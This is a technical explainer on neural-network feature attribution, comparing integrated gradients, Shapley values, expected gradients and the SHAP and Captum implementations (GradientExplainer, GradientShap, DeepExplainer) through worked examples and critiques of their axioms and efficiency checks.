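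For a baseline value function, each $v(S)$ is the network's output at one corner of the box between the baseline and the explained input. $F$ therefore agrees with the network at the $2^n$ corners and interpolates between them everywhere else. IG integrates the network's gradient. Applying IG to $F$ instead would give the baseline Shapley value. In the table, $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the rescaled features.

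| | Network on the box | Owen's $F$ | IG | Baseline Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | $\text{ReLU}(2z_a + z_b - 1)$ | $z_a + z_a z_b$ | $(4/3, 2/3)$ | $(3/2, 1/2)$ |
| Example 2 | $\min(3z_a, z_b)$ | $z_a z_b$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(1/2, 1/2)$ |
| $a^2 b$ | $z_a^2 z_b$ | $z_a z_b$ | $(2/3, 1/3)$ | $(1/2, 1/2)$ |

Example 2 and $a^2b$ have the same $F$ because their outputs agree at all four corners, so they must have the same Shapley values.

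Computing exact Shapley values with Owen's formula still takes a lot of computation, because the exact gradient of $F$ requires the output at every corner. Liu and colleagues instead sample subsets at 11 or 21 points along the diagonal. Their estimator is unbiased for a variant of the Shapley value that gives more weight to the smallest and largest subsets.

### When the two agree

IG equals the baseline Shapley value if the network is multilinear on the box, meaning that it is linear in each feature when the others stay fixed, as $ab$ is. The network and $F$ are then the same function. IG and the Shapley value also agree for additive functions, $f = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$, because both give feature $i$ its own effect, $g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i)$.

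Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, credit both cases to a 2011 paper by Sun and Sundararajan. They prove that IG and Shapley also agree on a wider class of functions, made up of products that apply the same function $h$ to each rescaled feature, such as $h(z_a)\,h(z_b)$, and sums of such products. Swapping two features in such a product doesn't change its value, so both methods must divide its effect equally. On the unit square, $a^2b^2$ is in this class but $a^2b$ is not, because its two factors differ. Hama and colleagues call the interactions in this class "still quite special".

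For a smooth function, IG and the Shapley value differ only in how they divide each Harsanyi dividend among its features. The Shapley value splits the dividend equally, while IG splits each of its Taylor terms in proportion to the features' exponents, as Rescale does within a single unit. IG therefore gives $a$ two thirds of $a^2b$.

Most ReLU networks with several interacting features are neither additive nor multilinear on the box. However, Hama and colleagues could choose the function inside the box because their value function, cohort Shapley, is defined only at the corners. It averages the outputs of data points that resemble the explained input on the features in $S$, and it needs no access to the model. They extended it to the interior by gradually reducing the weight of dissimilar points. When the number of features is much larger than the logarithm of the number of data points, the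 extended function is close to multilinear over most of the box, which suggests that IG will come close to the Shapley value. On a particle-physics problem with 16 features, IG ranked the features almost as well as exact cohort Shapley values did.

### The uniqueness dispute

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that IG is the only method with certain desirable properties. They first claimed that implementation invariance, linearity, efficiency and the dummy condition, under which a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero, are satisfied together only by path methods, which integrate the gradient along some path from the baseline to the explained input. They then claimed that the straight line, which IG uses, is the only path that always gives equal attributions to two interchangeable features with equal values and equal baselines.

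Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that this does not rule out Shapley values if a method may average over several paths. A baseline Shapley value averages over $n!$ paths along the edges of the box, each changing one feature at a time, and satisfies the same conditions. They called the choice between the two methods' attributions for a minimum function "somewhat subjective".

The first step relies on a theorem that Eric Friedman proved in 2004 for cost sharing. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed that the theorem does not apply to neural networks. Friedman considered only smooth cost functions that start at zero and never decrease, and only methods that never assign a negative share. In that setting, linearity, efficiency and the dummy condition restrict the methods to averages over monotone paths, on which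 no feature ever moves backwards. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, which admits methods that Friedman's conditions excluded.

Paths that double back are one example. Take $f = ab$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The path first goes once around the edges of the square, through $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ back to $(0,0)$, and then goes through $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Feature $a$ loses 1 when it falls while $b = 1$, and gains nothing either time it rises, because $b = 0$. The attributions are $(-1, 2)$. They correctly sum to 1, and the method satisfies the other conditions too, but $a$ gets a negative attribution although raising it never lowers the output.

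Lundstrom and colleagues fix the theorem by adding a condition called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no feature may get a negative attribution if the output never falls as any feature moves from its baseline value towards its explained value. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this condition along with linearity, efficiency and the dummy condition are exactly the averages over monotone paths. The result extends to ReLU networks if, for almost all of the paths, the part lying on a kink has zero length. But the theorem covers both IG, which uses a single path, and the Shapley value, which averages over $n!$ paths, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

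The second step also fails. Lundstrom and colleagues cite Lerma and Lucas (2021), who showed that other single paths satisfy every condition and are easy to construct. On one such path, each feature covers a fraction $t^{|\Delta x_i|}$ of its distance by time $t$. Features with equal values and equal baselines then move together, so symmetry holds. In Example 2, $a$ follows $3t^3$ and $b$ follows $t$. Feature $a$ is smaller until $t \approx 0.58$, so the attributions are about $(0.58, 0.42)$ instead of $(0,1)$.

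This path depends on the units of measurement, because the distance $|\Delta x_i|$ does. Sundararajan and Najmi exclude such methods by requiring that attributions stay the same when a feature changes its units or its zero point, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit. They keep linearity, symmetry and the dummy condition, and then add one further condition for each method:

- **Proportionality** leads to IG. If the function depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions must be proportional to the feature values.
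- **Demand monotonicity** leads to the baseline Shapley value. If the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution.

The proof for IG has the same gap as before. It writes a network as the difference of two cost functions and assumes that every attribution method divides those costs into non-negative shares. Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample and again close the gap by requiring non-decreasing positivity.

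The Shapley value and IG each violate a condition that the other satisfies. The Shapley value violates proportionality because it charges the two customers different amounts per unit, 34 and 46. IG violates demand monotonicity on $\min(a,b)$ with $b = 1$. Raising $a$ from 0.9 to 1.1 cuts its IG attribution from 0.9 to 0, although the output rises from 0.9 to 1. The same change raises the Shapley value of $a$ from 0.45 to 0.5.

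### Corner values or path values

In practice, IG needs less computation than Shapley sampling. Sampling one random order of the pixels in a $100 \times 100$ image takes about 10,000 model evaluations, while IG takes at most a few hundred gradient calls. Sundararajan and Najmi also prefer the inputs at which IG evaluates an image classifier. With a black baseline, these are darker and lighter versions of the same picture, whereas the corners used for Shapley values are patchworks of real and black pixels.

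Sundararajan and Najmi regard proportionality as slightly more principled on the cubic example, but find neither method clearly better for a minimum. For the minimum at $(5,1)$ with a zero baseline, the Shapley values are 0.5 each by their own definition, but they incorrectly give 2.5 and $-1.5$ and explain the negative value by saying that the second feature tends to lower the minimum.

The case for using only corner values is strongest when the points between the corners have no meaning. If $a$ and $b$ can only be 0 or 1, the functions $ab$, $a^2b$ and $ab^2$ make the same prediction for every possible input. The Shapley value of $a$ is $1/2$ for all three, but IG gives $a$ $1/2$, $2/3$ and $1/3$ respectively, because it depends on how the network behaves at values that never occur.

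Using corner values also avoids problems at kinks. At $(1,1)$, IG's path for $\min(a,b)$ runs along the kink, where the partial derivatives do not exist. Most software sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0. IG then gives $(1,0)$ if the network computes $a - \text{ReLU}(a - b)$, and $(0,1)$ if it computes $b - \text{ReLU}(b - a)$, so in practice it loses both symmetry and implementation invariance at this point. Lundstrom and colleagues proved more generally that IG can be hypersensitive to small input changes in a ReLU network, but not in a network whose gradient changes at a bounded rate. Baseline Shapley values are averages of differences between outputs, so they are continuous wherever the network is.

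Ancona and colleagues raise a further doubt in their 2019 paper. The Aumann–Shapley theory assumes that each player has a negligible effect, but a model may have only a few features, each with a large effect. IG meets this assumption by splitting each feature's change into small parts, which helps only if a partial change makes sense, as it does for a pixel's brightness but not for sex or occupation.

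Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That fits the choice between proportionality and demand monotonicity. But when the aim is to approximate baseline or marginal Shapley values, as it is for DeepSHAP, IG's difference from the corner values is an error. Expected gradients averages IG over a background set, but this does not generally remove the error.

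### Grid refinement and continuous inputs

*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) uses the link between the finite and continuous games by stopping the refinement partway. It explains the difference between an input and a counterfactual, such as a refused loan application and a changed version that would be approved. The method gives each feature its own effect in full, then divides the Harsanyi dividend of each group of features among its members by treating $m$ steps per feature as players. With $m = 1$ the members share equally, which gives the Shapley value, and for smooth models the shares approach IG as $m$ grows.

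Steps of the same feature are interchangeable, so the method only needs to track how many steps each feature has taken. For an interaction among $k$ features with $m$ steps each, this replaces about $2^{km}$ combinations with $(m+1)^k$ grid points. The number of grid points still grows exponentially with $k$, and Belahcen and Mussard consider the exact calculation practical for up to about six features. For categorical features, they mix the outputs at the two endpoints to avoid meaningless intermediate values.

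In a comparison using data about German loan applicants, the two ways of sharing ranked the features differently for 17 of 138 people with low scores, or 12.3 percent. For one applicant whose score rose by 0.66, equal sharing put credit history second with 0.18 and loans held elsewhere third with 0.13. With five steps per feature, credit history fell to third with 0.09 and loans held elsewhere moved up to second with 0.11, while the checking account stayed first and rose from 0.33 to 0.44.

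Belahcen and Mussard argue that equal sharing is biased, using the function $x_1x_2^2 + x_3$, where their method converges to the "ground truth" shares of $1/3$ and $2/3$ for the interaction. But they define the ground truth as the diagonal integral, so the Shapley value is wrong there by definition. They rely on the same definition in their heart-disease example, where refinement changes cholesterol's share of an interaction from 0.0034 to $-0.0044$ and they call the positive value a sign error. The two methods differed little in a test that did not rely on this definition, in which they changed pixels in order of attribution to turn a handwritten 1 into a 7. The classifier's probability for 7 reached one half after four pixels with their method and five with equal sharing, and the areas under the two curves were 0.893 and 0.892.

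Some combinations of the two approaches violate efficiency. *GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) weights subsets as the Shapley value does but integrates gradients along a path for each subset. For a multilinear function, the attributions for an interaction among $d$ features then sum to only $1/d$ of its true value, so the product of two features loses half of its credit.

Stiller and colleagues apply Aumann–Shapley values to neural operators, networks that take a whole function as input, such as the temperature along a rod, and predict another, such as the temperature some time later. The same network accepts the input on a grid of 128 points or 1,024, but Shapley values treat each grid point as a player, so changing the grid changes the game. They instead treat every location in the continuous domain as a player. They prove that, for a smooth network, this game has a unique Aumann–Shapley value, given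 by a version of the IG formula for functions. It assigns credit as a density over space, and integrating the density over a region gives that region's attribution.

Their method, OperatorSHAP, trains a second network to predict this density. Each training step switches a random set of regions from the baseline to the real input and compares the change in output with the credit the second network gives those regions. One forward pass of the trained network then yields attributions on any grid. Training takes as much computation as explaining 11,000 to 370,000 predictions with the sampling methods they compared it with.

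In OperatorSHAP, the players shrink as the grid gets finer, so the Aumann–Shapley assumption of infinitesimally small players is more natural than it is for a loan model with a few features. On a fluid-flow problem, Shapley values scaled by the number of grid points moved closer to the predicted density as the grid grew from 32 points to 128. The convergence theorem does not strictly cover the training procedure, because the theorem assumes one set of regions fixed in advance, while OperatorSHAP defines a new set for each grid.

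IG performed about as well as OperatorSHAP on most of the problems, which Stiller and colleagues attribute to the games being close to additive. It failed on a yes-or-no output that depended on whether a prediction crossed a threshold. Such an output has zero slope almost everywhere, so IG gave every location zero even when the output changed from 0 to 1. The derivation of efficiency does not apply to an output that jumps. Shapley values use only the outputs at the corners, so they still divide the full change.

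## How do expected gradients and GradientExplainer work?

Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over a background set. It estimates this average by random sampling, with one gradient per sample. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method to get attributions fast enough to use while training a network. The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. GradientExplainer implements the method in the SHAP library, and GradientShap implements it in Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models.

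### One expectation instead of many integrals

Averaging IG over a background set $D$ directly takes one integral per baseline:

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x' \in D} (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The integral from 0 to 1 is the mean of the derivative at a uniformly random $\alpha$, and the sum divided by $|D|$ is the mean over a randomly chosen baseline. Erion and colleagues therefore combine the two into a single expectation:

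$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right].$$

This leads to a short sampling loop:

1. Draw a baseline $x'$ at random from the background set.
2. Draw $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and find the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ on the line to the explained input.
3. Compute the gradient at that point with one backward pass.
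4. Multiply each derivative by the feature's difference from the baseline, $x_i - x'_i$.
5. Repeat these steps and average the results.

The sampling loop makes good use of a fixed number of gradients by drawing a new baseline for each one, so 200 gradients can cover as many as 200 baselines. A program could instead use the 200 gradients to integrate from 10 baselines, with 20 points on each line, but the result would then depend heavily on which 10 baselines it drew.

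Expected gradients inherits linearity and implementation invariance from IG. Erion and colleagues also state that it gives equal attributions to interchangeable features with equal values, but this is guaranteed only if swapping the two features throughout the background set leaves the set unchanged. For example, for $f = a + b$ at $(1,1)$ with the single baseline $(0, 0.5)$, the attributions are 1 and 0.5. Marginal Shapley values require the same condition.

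### Efficiency and sampling noise

The attributions from a single sample usually have the wrong sum, because they add up to the slope of the output at one point on the line, while $f(x) - f(x')$ is the average slope over the whole line. Sampling baselines at random adds a second error, because the model's mean output on the sampled baselines may differ from its mean output on the full background set. Efficiency therefore holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

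Take Example 1, $\text{ReLU}(2a + b - 1)$, with explained input $(1,1)$ and the background points $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$. From $(0,0)$, the unit is off for the first third of the line and on for the rest. From $(1,0)$, it is on throughout, and only $b$ changes. A sample can therefore have three outcomes:

| Sample | Probability | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline $(0,0)$, $\alpha < 1/3$ | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
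| Baseline $(0,0)$, $\alpha > 1/3$ | 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Baseline $(1,0)$, any $\alpha$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.5 |

None of the three outcomes has the correct sum of 1.5, but their mean does.

The estimate is unbiased for this mean. After $K$ samples, its standard error for feature $i$ is $\sigma_i/\sqrt{K}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of a single sample. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples, as it does for Shapley sampling. In Example 1, $\sigma$ is about 0.94 for $a$, 0.37 for $b$ and 1.12 for the sum, which gives these standard errors:

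| Samples | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.067 | 0.026 | 0.079 |
| 20,000 | 0.0067 | 0.0026 | 0.0079 |

The number of samples needed for a real network depends on how much the gradient varies between baselines and along each line. In their preprint, Erion and colleagues tested convergence on synthetic data with 60 features, some in highly correlated groups of three. They compared the attributions from smaller numbers of background samples with those from 1,000 and found little change beyond 100 to 200. This was an easy case because the target was a linear function of the features, and a network that learns such a function well has a nearly constant gradient.

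Erion and colleagues used 200 samples to compare expected gradients with IG on the same data. They used 18 scores, which measure how the model's output or error changes as features are masked or kept in order of attribution. Expected gradients did better on 17 of them, but the margins were small. On one score, expected gradients reached 3.61, compared with 3.54 for IG and 0.04 for plain gradients. The reported p-value of $7.2 \times 10^{-5}$ comes from a test that treats the 18 scores as independent trials. The scores are closely related variants computed on the same dataset, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

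### The gap that more samples leave

Expected gradients converges to an average of Aumann–Shapley values, one for each baseline. The marginal Shapley value is an average of baseline Shapley values, so the two generally differ. In the example above, expected gradients converges to $(0.67, 0.83)$, while the marginal Shapley values are $(0.75, 0.75)$, a gap of about 0.083 for each feature. With 200 samples, the noise in $a$ is nearly as large as this gap. Increasing the number of samples to 20,000 reduces the noise to less than a tenth of the gap but does not change the gap itself.

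According to the SHAP library's documentation, IG values are "a bit different from SHAP values", and sampling baselines from a background set adapts them to approximate SHAP values. This corrects the reference output, so the attributions sum in the limit to $f(x)$ minus the mean background output. But the method still follows straight lines through the interior of the box, while Shapley values use only its corners. As with IG, the resulting gap in values disappears if the network is additive or multilinear between the explained input and every baseline.

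G-DeepSHAP also gives the limit of $(0.67, 0.83)$ when it averages the Rescale rule over the same two baselines, because IG and Rescale agree on networks with one layer of nonlinear units and a linear output.

In deeper networks, the input to a later unit can change at a varying rate or even reverse direction. Expected gradients averages the product of the slopes along each route through the network, whereas Rescale calculates one overall slope per unit and multiplies these together. Two small networks with a zero baseline show that either method can be the more accurate one:

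| Network and explained input | Expected gradients (limit) | Rescale | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$ at $(3,1)$ | $(1.5, -0.5)$ | $(2, -1)$ | $(1.5, -0.5)$ |
| $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 1) + x_2 - 1)$ at $(1,1)$ | $(0.67, 0.33)$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ |

The first is the network $g$ from the discussion of implementation invariance. The input to its final unit falls from 0 to $-1/3$ before rising to 1, so the unit is on for only the second half of the line. Expected gradients accounts for this, while Rescale uses only the endpoints.

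In the second network, each feature raises the final unit's input by 1 overall, so Rescale splits the credit equally. But the final unit is on only for the last third of the line, where the output is twice as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. Expected gradients therefore gives $x_1$ twice as much credit as $x_2$, although neither feature can raise the output alone.

### GradientExplainer's options

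GradientExplainer needs a differentiable TensorFlow or PyTorch model and a background set of baselines. To explain why a network classified a handwritten digit as a seven rather than a one, for example, Erion and colleagues suggest using only images of ones as baselines.

GradientExplainer uses 200 samples per explanation by default. A random seed controls the choice of baselines, the points on the lines and any added noise. Running the explainer with several seeds shows how much an attribution varies because of random sampling, but it doesn't reveal the difference between Aumann–Shapley and Shapley values, which affects every run. The explainer can also return variances, but doesn't by default. For a classifier with many classes, users can limit the explanation to the highest-ranked outputs, which avoids computing gradients for the rest.

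A PyTorch user can pass GradientExplainer the model and one of its layers as a pair. The attributions then apply to the values entering that layer. SHAP's worked example *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)* does this for the seventh layer of VGG16, an image classifier. According to the example, a layer closer to the output is easier to explain than the original pixels. However, the players are now internal values of the network, so the attributions don't measure the contributions of individual pixels.

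The local smoothing option adds normally distributed noise to the explained input each time the explainer draws a sample. The idea comes from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input. The user sets the standard deviation of the noise, which is zero by default and must match the scale of the inputs. According to the VGG16 example, which uses 0.5, smoothing may capture correlated regions of an image better. With smoothing, the attributions describe an average over noisy inputs near $x$ instead of $x$ alone.

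### Captum's GradientShap

The documentation of Captum presents Gaussian noise as a regular step of GradientShap. The code adds noise to the input, draws a baseline and a point on the line between them, and multiplies the gradient by the difference between the noisy input and the baseline. However, the default standard deviation is zero. With the default settings, GradientShap is therefore ordinary expected gradients with very few samples:

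| | GradientExplainer (SHAP) | GradientShap (Captum) |
|---|---|---|
| Default number of samples | 200 | 5 |
| Default noise | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate layers | Model and layer passed as a pair | Separate layer version |
| Optional error information | Variances | Convergence delta |

With five samples in Example 1, the attribution for $a$ has a standard error of 0.42, which is large compared with its limit of 0.67. The example on Captum's PyPI page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, uses only four samples, with a noise level of 0.09.

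Noise can change the total attribution even with unlimited samples. For example, if the explained input and baseline of a single unit $\text{ReLU}(x)$ are both 0, the output is the same at both, so the attribution should be 0. With noise of standard deviation 1, the attribution instead converges to the mean of $\text{ReLU}$ over the noise, about 0.40.

The convergence delta compares the sum of the attributions with the change in output, separately for each sample. In Example 1, samples from the baseline $(0,0)$ have attributions that sum to 0 or 3, while the output changes by 2, so individual deltas can be large even when the code is working correctly. They average out to zero over many samples. However, the average delta can be close to zero even if the sampled baselines represent the background set poorly, because each delta is computed using the output at that sample's own baseline.

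A further problem is that the layer version can violate efficiency even in the limit of infinitely many samples. According to Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, it chooses a point between the baseline and the input, computes the gradient with respect to the layer, and multiplies it by the difference in the layer's activations. But a straight line in the input space usually becomes a bent path in the layer. For example, in a network with $h = \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ and output $\text{ReLU}(h - 1)$, $h$ rises by 2 and the output by 1 as $x$ rises from 0 to 3, but the output responds to $h$ only on the last third of the line. The attribution of $h$ therefore converges to $2 \times 1/3 \approx 0.67$ instead of the 1 that efficiency requires.

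Captum's documentation also states that GradientShap approximates SHAP values if the features are independent and the explanation model is linear between the inputs and the baselines. In Lundberg and Lee's terms, an explanation model is the sum of the attributions of the features that are present. It is linear for every method in this family, so this condition does not restrict the network. If the condition instead means that the network is linear along the line between the input and the baseline, it still does not guarantee the approximation. In Example 2, $\min(a,b)$ rises at a constant rate from $(0,0)$ to $(3,1)$, but expected gradients gives $(0,1)$ and the Shapley values are $(0.5, 0.5)$. Linearity across the whole box between the input and the baseline would be enough.

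Expected gradients can differ from the Shapley values even when the features are independent. Suppose the background set in Example 1 contains $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ equally often, which makes the two features independent. Expected gradients then converges to about $(0.83, 0.42)$, while the Shapley values are $(0.875, 0.375)$. Independence only makes the marginal and conditional Shapley values equal.

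### Attribution priors

Erion and colleagues developed expected gradients for attribution priors, which are penalties that steer a network towards attributions with some desired property during training. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; X, y) + \lambda\,\Omega\big(\Phi(\theta, X)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual prediction error of a network with weights $\theta$, $\Phi$ contains its attributions on the training data, $\Omega$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its strength. For an image classifier, the penalty might be the total difference between the attributions of neighboring pixels.

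Using IG for this purpose is slow, because every training step needs attributions and each attribution takes tens or hundreds of gradients. Earlier researchers found that it could make training up to 30 times slower. Expected gradients can work with a single sample per input at each step, using other inputs in the same training batch as baselines. Erion and colleagues argue that the noise averages out over thousands of steps, but this is not strictly true of every penalty. If an attribution is $+1$ in half of the samples and $-1$ in the other half, its mean is 0, but a penalty on its absolute value is 1 for every sample. Training on single samples with such a penalty therefore also penalizes variation in the gradient.

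In one of their main experiments, Erion and colleagues tested whether a prior could help a network learn from very few patients. The data came from NHANES I, the health survey that Chen and colleagues also used, and contained 35 measurements for about 13,000 people. The networks predicted who would still be alive after ten years. Each network trained on only 100 people, with another 100 used to choose the strength of the penalty and everyone else used for testing. Erion and colleagues repeated this with 200 random samples. Their prior rewarded attributions with a high Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, so that a few features would receive most of the attribution. Because the training sets were small, they used all 100 training examples as baselines rather than a single one.

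Networks trained with this prior had a higher average AUC than networks trained with penalties on the weights, penalties on the gradients or no penalty ($p < 10^{-4}$ in each comparison). They were also sparser, but this result is less informative because sparsity was measured with the same Gini coefficient that the prior rewarded. Applying the Gini penalty to gradients instead of expected gradients also made the networks sparser, but they predicted no better than networks with ordinary penalties on the weights.

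In a second experiment, a model predicted how tumor cells from 218 leukemia patients would respond to 145 drugs. The prior encouraged the model to give similar attributions to genes that interact. Over ten training runs, the prior improved predictions for new patients ($p = 0.002$). Using a randomly rearranged gene network gave no significant improvement ($p = 0.23$), and neither did applying the same penalty to gradients. The improvement therefore depended on both the biological information and the attribution method.

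The trade-off was larger for images. On CIFAR-10, a prior for smooth attributions more than doubled accuracy on very noisy images but reduced accuracy on clean ones from 93 to 85 percent. When Erion and colleagues allowed clean accuracy to fall by only about one percentage point, robustness improved modestly, and a penalty on gradients also gave a small improvement. The smoothness prior worked better with expected gradients than with standard IG, mostly because expected gradients uses random points on the line. Expected gradients with a single baseline also made the network much more robust, but only the version with many baselines could highlight important regions in both the foreground and the background.

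## What does DeepExplainer compute in practice, and which networks can it handle?

DeepExplainer is the class in the SHAP library that runs DeepSHAP on TensorFlow and PyTorch models. It applies DeepLIFT's Rescale rule to each baseline separately and averages the attributions, so it follows the corrected algorithm rather than the 2017 version with a mean baseline. Its rules apply directly to weighted sums and simple activation functions. Other operations need their own rules, and if a rule is missing, the attributions usually add up to the wrong total.

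### Backpropagation with replaced slopes

Deep-learning libraries already contain code for backpropagation. DeepExplainer reuses this code and replaces only the derivatives of nonlinear operations. An older version of its TensorFlow implementation, SHAP's *deep_tf.py*, works in four steps:

1. Copy the explained input once for each background sample, and stack the copies and the samples in one batch.
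2. Run the batch through the network. Every operation then holds its values for the explained input in the first half of the batch and its values for the baselines in the second half.
3. Backpropagate from the output. At each nonlinear operation, subtract one half from the other and use (change in output) / (change in input) instead of the derivative. Linear operations keep their ordinary derivatives.
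4. Multiply the results by the differences between the explained input and each baseline, and average over the baselines.

According to a comment in the code, the package does not use the RevealCancel rule for ReLU units. DeepExplainer therefore makes the same error as the Rescale rule on $\min(a,b)$ when a network computes the minimum with a ReLU.

SHAP's documentation describes the background samples as approximating conditional expectations. However, the code averages over the same samples regardless of the input being explained, so it estimates the marginal Shapley value.

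Like DeepLIFT, the code uses the ordinary derivative when the input to an activation function barely changes, here by less than $10^{-6}$. For $\text{ReLU}(a - b + 1)$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, this gives the exact Shapley values, $(1,-1)$. For $\text{ReLU}(a - b)$, both features still get attributions of 0 because the derivative is 0 at the kink.

### Max pooling and operations with two inputs

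For max pooling, the TensorFlow code gives all the credit to a single value instead of using Lundberg and Lee's Shapley formula. This is the largest value in the explained input if the maximum is higher there than in the baseline, and the largest value in the baseline if the maximum is lower, in which case the credit is negative. In the example of the three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions, this rule gives $(5, 0, 0)$, while the Shapley values are $(3, 2, 0)$. DeepLiftShap, the equivalent class in Captum, uses the same rule. The credit always adds up to the change in the maximum, because the value that gets it must differ from the value at the same position in the other input.

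The code does use Shapley values for some operations with two varying inputs, such as products, quotients and minimums. If an operation $g(u, v)$ has baseline values $u'$ and $v'$, then $u$ receives

$$C_u = \tfrac12\big[g(u,v) - g(u',v)\big] + \tfrac12\big[g(u,v') - g(u',v')\big],$$

which is the average of what it adds when it arrives last and when it arrives first. This corrects the product $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\text{ReLU}(x_2)$, for which the common form of DeepLIFT gave $(1,1)$ at $(2,1)$. Each factor now receives half of the output's rise from 0 to 1, and the attributions are the exact values, $(0.5, 0.5)$.

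The rule is also exact for $\min(a,b)$ if the programmer calls the library's minimum operation instead of writing $a - \text{ReLU}(a - b)$. DeepLIFT is not implementation invariant, so two ways of writing the same function can produce different explanations.

### How many background samples?

The running time grows linearly with the size of the background set. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 random samples for a good estimate of the model's expected output and 1,000 for a very good one, and advises against using the whole training set. The older TensorFlow code warns above 5,000 samples.

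With $N$ samples, the standard error of the estimate falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ and the variance as $1/N$. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 takes ten times the computation and reduces the standard error by a factor of about 3.2. The documentation incorrectly gives $1/\sqrt{N}$ as the rate for the variance.

Unlike expected gradients, DeepExplainer doesn't draw random points during the calculation, so repeated runs with the same background set give the same attributions, apart from rounding. To see the sampling error, the user has to repeat the calculation with other background sets, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

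### The additivity check

By default, DeepExplainer tests efficiency after each explanation by comparing the sum of the attributions with $f(x)$ minus the mean output on the background set. In the older TensorFlow code, a gap of 0.01 or more raises an error. The error message gives rounding or an operation that the code does not fully support as possible causes. SHAP's *Releases* lists the same check as new for PyTorch models in version 0.43.0, from October 2023.

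An operation without a rule keeps its ordinary derivative. Suppose the ReLU in Example 1, $\text{ReLU}(2a + b - 1)$ at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, had no rule. The TensorFlow code takes its multipliers from the baselines' half of the batch, where the unit is off, so it would return $(0,0)$. Captum takes them from the explained input's half and would return $(2,1)$. The attributions should sum to 2, but these sum to 0 and 3. Bug reports from April 2024 in SHAP's *Issues* include a TensorFlow model whose attributions did not match its output and a PyTorch layer that DeepExplainer did not recognize.

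Reusing a module within a network can also cause errors. PyTorch tools often attach the recorded values to the module, so a ReLU module's second run overwrites the record from its first. Captum detects the missing record during the backward pass and stops with an error. Without that check, it would apply the slope from the second use to both, and the total would usually be wrong. Creating a separate module for each use avoids the problem.

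The check has blind spots even for the total:

- The tolerance in the TensorFlow code is a fixed number. If the output differs from the background mean by only 0.005, attributions of zero for every feature would pass. If the output is in the tens of thousands, rounding alone may cause a failure.
- The comparison comes after averaging over the baselines, so an error of $+0.5$ for one baseline can cancel an error of $-0.5$ for another.

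Users can switch the check off with `check_additivity=False`, which removes the error message but doesn't change the attributions. The developers of one project did this in their own tests after the check failed, and noted on GitHub that "you might get inaccurate shap values".

Passing the check shows only that the attributions have the right total. For example, the max-pooling attributions $(5,0,0)$ pass because they sum to 5, as the Shapley values do.

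### Shuffled DNA as a background set

Genomics researchers use these methods to find which letters of a DNA sequence drive a prediction, such as whether a protein will bind to the sequence. An all-zeros baseline would represent a sequence with no letters. A common alternative is to shuffle the explained sequence while preserving the count of each pair of neighboring letters, which keeps the overall composition similar but breaks up most motifs. Each explained sequence then has its own background set, and the attributions account for the difference between its prediction and those for random sequences of similar composition.

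tangermeme, a Python library for genomics, creates these shuffles automatically. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* compares its results with Captum's on BPNet, a convolutional network that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds in sequences of 2,114 letters. The network has two outputs, the total number of sequencing reads and their distribution over 1,000 positions. For the total, the two libraries gave the same attributions, and the gap between the two sides of the efficiency equation was about $10^{-7}$ for each of the 20 shuffled baselines.

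To explain the distribution, the test reduced it to one number, the sum of each position's score times its softmax probability. Neither library had a rule for the custom layer that did the multiplication, and the gaps rose to between 0.66 and 1.40. tangermeme issued a warning, but Captum did not. After the user registered the layer as nonlinear, the gaps fell below $10^{-6}$.

The faulty attributions still looked plausible. In a sequence with the strong motif AGATAAG, they highlighted the right letters but exaggerated their importance. In a sequence with the weaker motif GATAA, they also highlighted the motif, but the highlighting disappeared once the layer had a rule. The network's predicted distribution for that sequence had no clear peak, which supports the attributions computed with the rule.

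However, registering the layer guarantees only that the attributions add up to the right total. The rule divides the change in each product by the change in the score at the same position. But each probability depends on the scores at all 1,000 positions, so part of the change in each product comes from scores at other positions. The tutorial treats small gaps in the total as a sign that the attributions are correct, but it does not compare the attributions with sampled Shapley values.

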